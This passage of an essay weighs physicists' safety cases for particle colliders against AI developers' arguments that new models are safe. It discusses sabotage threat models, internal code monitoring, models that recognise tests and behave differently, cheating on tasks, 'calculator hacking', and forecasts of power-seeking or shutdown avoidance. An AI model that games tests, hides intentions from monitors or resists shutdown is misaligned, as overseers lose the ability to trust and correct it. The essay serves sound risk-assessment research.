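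The physicists also knew the worst case for each uncertain input. AI theory partly meets this condition. More compute reliably lowers the loss, so a cautious analyst could assume the largest training run anyone can afford. But on a single task, more compute can help or hurt, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Simon and colleagues also say that the emerging theory favours accurate predictions of the average case over "rigorous worst-case bounds". Older learning theory includes such bounds, but mainly for simple systems, and modern networks perform better than it can guarantee. These bounds also limit how badly a model will do at its task, whereas ruling out a dangerous ability requires a limit on how well it will do.

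The remaining condition was a complete list of the processes that could feed the fire. AI researchers have such a list for training, and they can inspect everything on it: the network's design, the data, the objective and the rule for updating the network's weights. But the routes from a trained model to a catastrophe also depend on the people who use it, the tools and other AI systems it can reach, and the defences it meets. No theory of deep learning covers those. Even for networks, Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many special cases, and a catastrophe might well begin with one of them.

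## Arguments from what has already happened safely

Physicists have also had to assess possible catastrophes that their theories could not fully describe. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together head-on. Some people feared that the collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Nobody could calculate reliably whether such matter was possible, so physicists looked for places where similar collisions had already happened in nature.

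### Counting nature's collisions

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three dangers. RHIC might make a black hole. It might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space changes into a different state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Or it might make a strangelet, a lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with negative charge would attract a nucleus, absorb it and grow, and could continue until it had converted the whole planet.

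Jaffe and colleagues thought that stable strangelets were unlikely and that negatively charged ones were extremely unlikely. They could not settle either point by calculation because the equations for the forces between quarks, though well established, are very hard to solve for a strangelet.

The argument from precedent doesn't need a theory that gives a safety margin. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, including heavy nuclei, and they have been hitting other nuclei for billions of years. If collisions like RHIC's could start a catastrophe, some of these natural collisions would have done so, and astronomers would see the damage. They see none, so the chance of catastrophe per collision is unlikely to be much more than one divided by the number of natural collisions. Multiplying that figure by the number of collisions planned at RHIC gives a bound on the risk of the experiment.

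Jaffe and colleagues counted about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei that were comparable to RHIC's and happened near enough and long enough ago for the effects of any vacuum decay to have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the upper bound on the probability that it triggers vacuum decay in that time is about 2 × 10^−36. Counting only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold weakens the bound to about 2 × 10^−26.

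For strangelets they used the Moon, which has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. The number of relevant collisions depends on how closely they have to resemble RHIC's:

| Collisions on the Moon in 5 billion years | Number | Multiple of RHIC's planned total |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 10^28 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at that lower energy | 10^23 | 5 × 10^11 |
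| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^22 | 10^11 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^17 | 10^6 |

An exact match would be gold colliding with gold, but gold is so scarce on the Moon that such collisions set no useful limit. The argument therefore assumes that somewhat different collisions are just as able to start the catastrophe. A looser standard of similarity lowers the bound but makes this assumption more doubtful.

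### Products that move too fast

The two beams in RHIC have equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray striking the Moon hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates may keep moving at nearly the speed of light. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, saw that this difference could undermine the argument from the Moon's survival. A strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up when it hit a nucleus. Cosmic rays could therefore have made strangelets on the Moon throughout its history that all broke up before stopping, while a slow one from RHIC would survive.

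This would happen only if strangelets always emerged at rest relative to the centre of the collision, which Jaffe and colleagues considered unrealistic. They agreed that the Moon's survival would prove nothing useful if strangelets did always emerge that way.

Dar and colleagues therefore considered natural head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas formed a new star. It would then convert the star into strange matter, probably in an explosion resembling a supernova, so the number of supernovae astronomers observe limits how often this could happen.

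Let p be the chance that one collision like RHIC's makes a slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets, gathered over ten billion years. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars a year. Such a galaxy has fewer than 5 supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues argued that strangelets could not cause as many as half of them without astronomers noticing. This gives

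2.5 × 10^16 × p < 2.5 × 10^−3, so p < 10^−19

At 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, the annual risk from RHIC is below 1 in 500 million.

This bound would also fail if strangelets survived for longer than a ten-millionth of a second but eventually decayed. Those made in space would disappear before a star could form around them, while one made at RHIC would still have time to reach ordinary matter. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined possible flaws in these bounds and noted that the flaws don't affect the theoretical arguments against strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on those theoretical arguments. One model, which they thought generous, predicted one small negative strangelet per 10^46 collisions. They also pointed out that no bound can hold if critics may assume any physics they like.

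### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Jaffe and colleagues calculated a safety margin for black holes at RHIC. On a scale where a black hole forms at 1, they put RHIC's collisions at 10^−22, even if all the energy were squeezed into an unrealistically small space. But they assumed that gravity has its familiar strength at very short distances, and it could be far stronger there if space has extra dimensions.

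*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the safety argument for colliders changed. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, might make them. A 2003 CERN report argued that the black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists widely accepted but had never observed. A leading theorist questioned that process in 2004, and CERN commissioned another analysis.

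Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, considered the case in which Hawking radiation does not happen. Most black holes from particle collisions would start with an electric charge, and electrical forces would slow them as they passed through matter. The Earth could stop the lighter ones and the Sun could stop the rest. If the LHC can make such black holes, cosmic rays must already have made many of them, and the Earth and the Sun have survived.

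The difficult case is a black hole that is stable and loses its charge. It would interact only through gravity, so one made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth or the Sun, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Fast strangelets left the same gap in the Moon argument. Giddings and Mangano closed the gap for black holes by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes.

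How quickly a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger form to its familiar one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to grow dangerous than the solar system has left. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would destroy white dwarfs in much less than a billion years, but astronomers know that some have lasted at least that long. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every possible distance.

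Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. Both assumptions err on the side of overstating the danger, like those in the atmospheric ignition calculation. If space had three extra dimensions, for instance, a black hole would need at least 6 billion years to grow large in the Earth, but at most about 80 million years to consume a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun.

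Johnson is suspicious because the reasons kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and one of CERN's leading theorists later called the outcome of the reviews "a foregone conclusion". That is a good reason to want outside checks, but it doesn't weaken the white dwarf argument, which anyone with the training can check against public astronomical data.

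### How small the bound has to be

Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this does not follow from their bound on the risk. An annual risk just under 1 in 500 million would make disaster quite likely at some point in that period. The bound shows only that disaster is unlikely early in the period.

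Kent's main complaint was that nobody had asked how small the bound needed to be. Over RHIC's ten planned years, Dar and colleagues' bound on the risk is 2 × 10^−8. Multiplying that by the six billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the figure with British policy on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the risk of serious harm to a small group of people below one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth would require a risk well below 10^−15 a year, and counting future generations would lower the limit to below 10^−22.

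In an early version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such remarks after Kent objected, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

Kent acknowledged that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. But he argued that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were equal to the bound. The supernova bound fails this test, so it is not a complete safety case, though it can still support the theoretical arguments.

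### Survivors only see survival

Arguments from survival also face a selection effect, meaning that the way the evidence reaches us filters out the cases that would count against the conclusion. If vacuum decay had destroyed our part of the universe, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if a typical region of space lasted only 10,000 years. The Earth's survival therefore cannot show that such catastrophes are rare.

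One way to avoid survivorship bias is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. The other planets in the solar system have not collapsed into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because it would reach us as soon as we could see it.

For that case Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth. Suppose catastrophes strike a region on average once every τ years. The share of regions still intact after a time t is then

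e^(−t/τ)

The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, only about 1 region in 9,000 would have lasted that long, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with estimates of when habitable planets formed and concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They took natural events to be at least a thousand times more frequent than similar events in accelerators, which put the annual risk from accelerators below 10^−12.

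In a reply, Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* argues that the calculation contains a basic error. If catastrophes destroy only planets that already exist, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whether it formed early or late, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence of how common catastrophes are. Kent is right about strangelets, black holes and asteroids. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, the danger for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument, because habitable planets could not form later in a region that had already decayed. Kent also questioned the factor of a thousand, since under more cautious assumptions Jaffe and colleagues' evidence supports only a factor of ten.

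### When the argument itself may be wrong

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) used this case to argue that when reports give a very small probability of catastrophe, that probability assumes their argument is sound, and the argument may be flawed.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so X can happen in two ways, and the total probability is their sum:

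P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, so P(X|A) is 10^−9. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The risk would be about the same even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, as Bethe said atmospheric ignition was.

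One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far more than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

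To estimate that chance more carefully, Ord and colleagues divide a scientific argument into theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general science, the model applies it to the case at hand, and the calculation produces the number. If T, M and C mean that each of these is good enough for the purpose, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Lord Kelvin relied on a faulty theory when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years from the way it loses heat. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. Ord and colleagues give Castle Bravo as an example of a faulty model, but they rely on the lithium explanation that Bates and Chadwick have since rejected. Their example of a faulty calculation is the Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. As with the ignition calculation,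 conservative inputs don't protect against any of these errors.

The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the danger real. For example, the gap Tegmark and Bostrom found in the safety case for RHIC gave no new reason to expect a disaster. But a low value for P(X|not A) still needs its own evidence, which a second argument can supply if it doesn't share the first one's premises. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for providing such backup arguments. If black holes don't evaporate, the argument about charge still applies, and if that fails too, the argument from white dwarfs remains.

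### Earlier models as evidence about new ones

Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their bound does not cover disasters that become possible only with new technology. Nothing like a language model has existed in nature for billions of years, so AI developers have to use the much shorter record of their own earlier models.

Anthropic makes this argument in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The danger is sabotage, in which an AI model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Many people had used the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes for high-stakes work, and Anthropic saw none of the warning signs it would expect if that model had been consistently pursuing harmful goals. Opus 4.6 is similar in training and ability, so Anthropic considers it very unlikely to have such goals.

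An appendix draws three further conclusions from the similarity. Opus 4.5 was poor at scheming subtly even when testers tried to make it do so, so Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be good enough at it to avoid detection in every test. Earlier models behaved much the same in testing as in real use, which suggests that the tests were reasonably thorough. Because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in use, Anthropic was more willing to let it help run and score the tests of Opus 4.6.

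Anthropic says this argument is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe. It works only when the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no serious warning signs under close observation. Anthropic also accepts that a model might behave well for months because it could not risk being caught, but considers this very unlikely in current models.

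METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines a closely matching report on the same model. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it disputed the similarity between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It had seen confidential details of how scale and training had changed, and it thought the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It considered this a minor issue that was very unlikely to change the conclusion. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, because Anthropic removed part of its discussion of the differences from the public version to protect intellectual property.

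METR also said that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This reasoning is sensible, but that evidence came only after the release, whereas the evidence from white dwarfs existed long before anyone switched on the LHC.

### Where the comparison with colliders fails

The continuity argument is closer to an argument from earlier collider experiments than to the one from cosmic rays. CERN's NA50 experiment had already recorded as many collisions between lead nuclei as RHIC would produce in a century, and the Earth had survived. Dar and colleagues did not consider this enough, because NA50's collisions had about a twelfth of RHIC's energy per nuclear particle and a dangerous effect might begin only at higher energies. They turned to cosmic rays, which reach RHIC's energies and far higher ones.

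A new AI model that is more capable than any before it can be compared only with weaker systems, just as RHIC could have been compared only with a lower-energy experiment if NA50 had been the sole precedent. Jaffe and colleagues had well-tested laws for judging which differences matter, so they could argue that RHIC differed only slightly from conditions physicists had already explored. AI developers have no such laws, and a small increase in general ability can matter much more at one point than at another, as in the counting game.

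Earlier models may have a clean record because they had no harmful goals, or because they could not act on such goals effectively. In the second case, the record is like the Moon's in Dar and colleagues' worst case, where strangelets form but never survive long enough to do damage. A more capable model could then cause harm where earlier ones could not. Anthropic responds that less capable models with harmful goals would make clumsy attempts, and that people would notice some of them. People would also survive these attempts and could report them, which makes the selection effect less of a problem.

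That answer depends on how much people can see. A Moon made of strange matter would be obvious, but sabotage in a large codebase might not be. In early 2026, Anthropic's automated monitor checked at least a tenth of Claude's code edits and commands for most employees. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. After more automatic filtering, a researcher read summaries of the remaining cases and about 20 full records. METR noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed and suspected there was more. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 was also significantly better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to, although METR learned that flaws in the experiment had probably inflated the result. The appendix predicted that this kind of ability would remain weak.

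The record for any one model is also short. The Moon has been exposed to cosmic rays for billions of years, but METR had a few weeks of public use to go on. Later in 2026, Anthropic published system cards for new models only three weeks apart. If people infer each model's safety only from the model before it, small changes can add up to a model very different from the one that people observed for longest. The record can also get worse, as it did with the test incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate for Mythos 5.1.

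Ord and colleagues' formula shows that the risk depends heavily on whether the continuity argument is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument has a 1 in 10 chance of failing for a particular new model, and that catastrophe would then have a 1 in 100 chance. The risk is 1 in 1,000, even if the argument would rule out catastrophe completely when sound. METR found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning about what to expect from its training methods, so it would be hard to defend putting the chance of a flaw in the argument as low as the 1 in 1,000 used in the physics example.

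METR suggested strengthening the similarity claim by running or citing experiments showing that changes of the same size in scale and training had little effect on a model's alignment. Such experiments could show how large a step the argument can safely cover, at least for models no more capable than those tested.

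## How low a risk testing can establish

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the record of earlier models can test the new one directly. In the best case, the trials are independent, they are a large random sample of the situations the model will be used in, and the grader catches every failure. If the model passes every trial under these conditions, the developer can calculate a statistical upper bound on its failure rate without a theory of how it works.

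### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails on a random task. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is

(1 − p)^n

A long clean run is unlikely if p is high. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

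p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time.

Ten thousand clean tests therefore put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 may be good enough for a spelling checker, but a model that failed at that rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses.

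Suppose the developer wants the chance of even one failure in a billion uses to stay below 0.1%. When failures are rare, that chance is about a billion times p, the chance of failure on a single use, so p must be below 0.001 divided by 10^9, which is 10^−12. Showing this takes about 3 trillion tests without a failure, by the rule of three. At a thousand tests a second, they would take 95 years. A billion uses is also a low figure, since *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day.

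The target failure rate could be higher, because most failures are not catastrophes. If only one dangerous answer in a million led to a catastrophe, a failure rate of 10^−6 would meet the same standard, and 3 million clean tests would be enough, which developers can run. But the tests bound only the rate of dangerous answers. The one-in-a-million figure depends on everything that happens after such an answer, so it would need separate evidence, such as a study of who asks for dangerous information and what else they would need to cause a catastrophe.

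### Why aircraft software can't be tested to a billionth

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to occur less than about once in 10^9 flight hours. Two papers published in 1993 concluded that testing could not show that software meets such a standard: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London.

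A billion hours is about 114,000 years. For 95% confidence, the rule of three requires three times as long without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers could run 10,000 copies of the system side by side and finish in 34 years, but each copy would need its own realistic simulation of flight.

Butler and Finelli also examined a way around the problem, in which several teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority output. If each of two versions fails once in 1,000 uses, and they fail independently, both fail together once in a million. Testers could then establish a modest failure rate for each version and multiply the rates. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Showing that the failures are independent would take about as many tests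 as checking the whole system. The same objection applies when an AI developer multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of a second model that monitors it.

AI developers can run more trials than aircraft engineers can, because models are easy to copy and a chatbot answers in seconds. Millions of trials are routine. This advantage shrinks for agents, because when a task takes an agent a full day, each trial takes a day too, and trillions of such trials are infeasible.

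### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, while a Bayesian analysis also uses what people knew before the test. The analyst starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises those probabilities as results come in.

Someone with no idea of the failure rate might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m trials are also clean is then

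(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A model that has gone n tests without a failure has about an even chance of going another n uses without one. Littlewood and Strigini showed equivalently that a system with a thousand hours of failure-free operation has an even chance of lasting another thousand. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a model's chance of going a billion uses without one is about 1 in 100,000.

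A more optimistic prior gives a very different answer. Suppose the analyst assigns a 50% chance to the model never failing and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible failure rates. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the model never fails rises to 99.99%. A feasible number of tests would then seem to rule out failure.

The result depends on how often a flawed model would fail, though. Suppose instead that it would fail once in a million uses. Such a model passes 10,000 tests 99% of the time, so passing them all is little evidence that a model has no flaw. The chance that the model never fails rises only from 50% to about 50.25%. If it is flawed, it will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses.

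Testing can quickly rule out common failures, but it barely changes the estimated probability of very rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a feasible test can leave an assessor confident of extreme reliability only if the assessor was almost that confident beforehand. The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could base that initial confidence on the energy balance. AI developers would have to base theirs on the similarity between new models and earlier ones or on an understanding of training, and METR found both grounds weaker than Anthropic had suggested.

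### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues try to get more information out of each test by measuring how likely each question is to draw out the dangerous behaviour. In an ordinary safety test, the model is asked each question once and either passes or fails. A question with a 0.1% chance of drawing out that behaviour would almost always count as a pass. In a large set, a few questions will have much higher chances than the rest.

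They forecast how high the chance would be for the worst question in a set far larger than the one they tested. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n exceeds. Under one of the three standard patterns that extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, allows for rare high values,

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

for large n. They fitted c and k to the ten highest chances in the test set. To take invented numbers, suppose −ln Q(n) is 8 for 100 questions and 4 for 1,000. The worst question's chance of success has then risen from 0.03% to about 2%. If −ln Q(n) keeps halving with every tenfold increase, the chance will be 14% at 10,000 questions and 37% at 100,000. A developer could see trouble coming even though almost every test so far had ended in a refusal.

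Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using computer-written questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For most experiments they measured the probability of one particular answer containing the instructions, which takes little compute. With 900 questions, they forecast the worst result among 90,000 questions to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the extreme ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

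Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match how it acts in open-ended work.

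These are good estimates, but a method whose forecasts are too low a third of the time doesn't give a bound. No forecast covered a deployment more than a thousand times the size of the test, though Jones and colleagues think that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. The curve has better theoretical support than NASA's formula for seal erosion had, provided that the test set is large enough to show how the extreme cases behave, which the test set alone can't confirm. If a failure needs a trigger that no test question comes close to, the ten highest chances won't reflect it.

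### Estimating rare outputs from inside a model

Another approach uses a model's internal workings to estimate probabilities that sampling can't reach. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a small-scale version of the problem, using very small language models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random strings of text or code and asked how often a model would choose a given token (a word or piece of a word) next. They picked tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured by running each model about 4 billion times on each kind of input. The methods being tested were allowed only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

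One method, importance sampling, draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects the estimate for drawing them too often. Suppose a model fails whenever it sees a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. A tester can draw inputs so that half of them contain the word. The word is then 500,000 times as common as normal, so each failure is counted as 1/500,000 of a failure. Half the trials fail, and the estimate is one in a million, which is the true rate.

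The other method needs no failing input. Wu and Hilton recorded the numbers inside the model just before it chose a token, and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,000 real records into about 4 billion artificial ones, and they counted how many of these would produce the rare token.

Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods, and both did better than plain sampling. But importance sampling relies on a search for inputs that cause the failure. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, as it would be for a safe model. Wu and Hilton therefore remained interested in the other method, which might work when the search fails.

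Its weakness is that uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the recombination tends to overestimate the probability of rare events for this reason. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into stages. A probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which a computer can estimate from a manageable sample. At every stage, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the rare token and explores around them.

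When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older recombination method could score better because it tended to overestimate the danger in these experiments. Parulekar and Liu suggest that it may therefore be preferable for catastrophic-risk audits. But nobody has shown that it must overestimate the danger, as the physicists' worst-case cross section did.

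Nearly two years after Wu and Hilton's paper, the research still covered only models with four or fewer layers and the choice of a single token. A plan to sabotage a laboratory might take an agent thousands of tokens and many actions, and the tester would have to specify precisely which sequences count as sabotage.

### When use differs from the test

All the figures so far assume that the trials resemble real use, and small departures from that can weaken the bound a lot. If 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios with 100 minor variations each, and the variations make no difference, the developer has only 100 independent trials and a bound of 3%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles, and if it misses every failure of one kind, the tests give no bound on failures of that kind.

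Users also look for failures. Suppose each attempt to extract dangerous instructions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, which is well within the bound set by 10,000 tests with no failures. Someone who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then publish the successful prompt, which lets anybody produce what was a very rare failure. Jones and colleagues left out attackers who adapt to the model's replies, and their forecasts apply only if questions in deployment come from the same source as those in the test.

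OpenAI has tried to make tests representative by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team compared its forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

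When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The simulation's forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

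Williams and colleagues traced most of that error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Engineers may be able to fix these differences, and the method could then become the best available way to estimate ordinary misbehaviour before a release. It still would not detect failures as rare as those that matter for catastrophe. The study set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. A failure a thousand times rarer would go unnoticed and still happen many times a day across billions of queries.

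### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it classifies its situation as real use. Then only the tests it misclassifies as real use are informative. If these make up 1% of 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. If the model detects every test, the tests give no bound.

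Companies depend heavily on such tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie release decisions to risk thresholds, which they judge partly from evaluations. It treats evaluation awareness as a threat to tests of both behaviour and dangerous capability. In capability tests, a model's full ability is already difficult to draw out, and a model that recognises the test might also hold back.

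Evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then remarked less often that it was in a test and misbehaved more, so some of its good behaviour in tests had apparently depended on recognising them.

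The size and direction of the effect differ between models. For the November 2026 LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, tests of Fable 5.2 in an obviously artificial setting could underestimate its cheating about fivefold.

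OpenAI found a gap in the other direction, with models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six showed this gap. It was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved the score substantially in opposite directions.

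The two results may be compatible. The line that peralice added mentions that the benchmark measures behaviour, so it reveals part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it is a test. Together, the results mean that testers can't assume which way a test shifts a model's behaviour, since the direction can depend on what the model guesses about the test. If models always behaved worse in tests, a clean run would be a conservative result, and if they always behaved better, testers would at least know which way to correct.

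More models can also now tell when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. While working through one scenario, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted that the scenario was probably fictional. More realistic tests can reduce this awareness. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, models suspected a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

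Testers learn about much of this from the reasoning that models write out before acting, and that source is becoming less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reported on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the accompanying technical report, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. If a model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has, its transcript will look like that of a model that was fooled.

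OpenAI no longer relies on fixed tests alone. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes them as one method alongside monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour. Hsu and Arnesen report that the company has also begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This is sensible, but data on real use arrive only after the model is deployed.

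### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Testing has an advantage over any argument from theory because the tester works with the actual system, including any flaws its designers overlooked. The tester also doesn't need a complete list of possible causes, which the ignition bound required. The designers of Castle Bravo learned that their prediction was wrong only by setting off the bomb.

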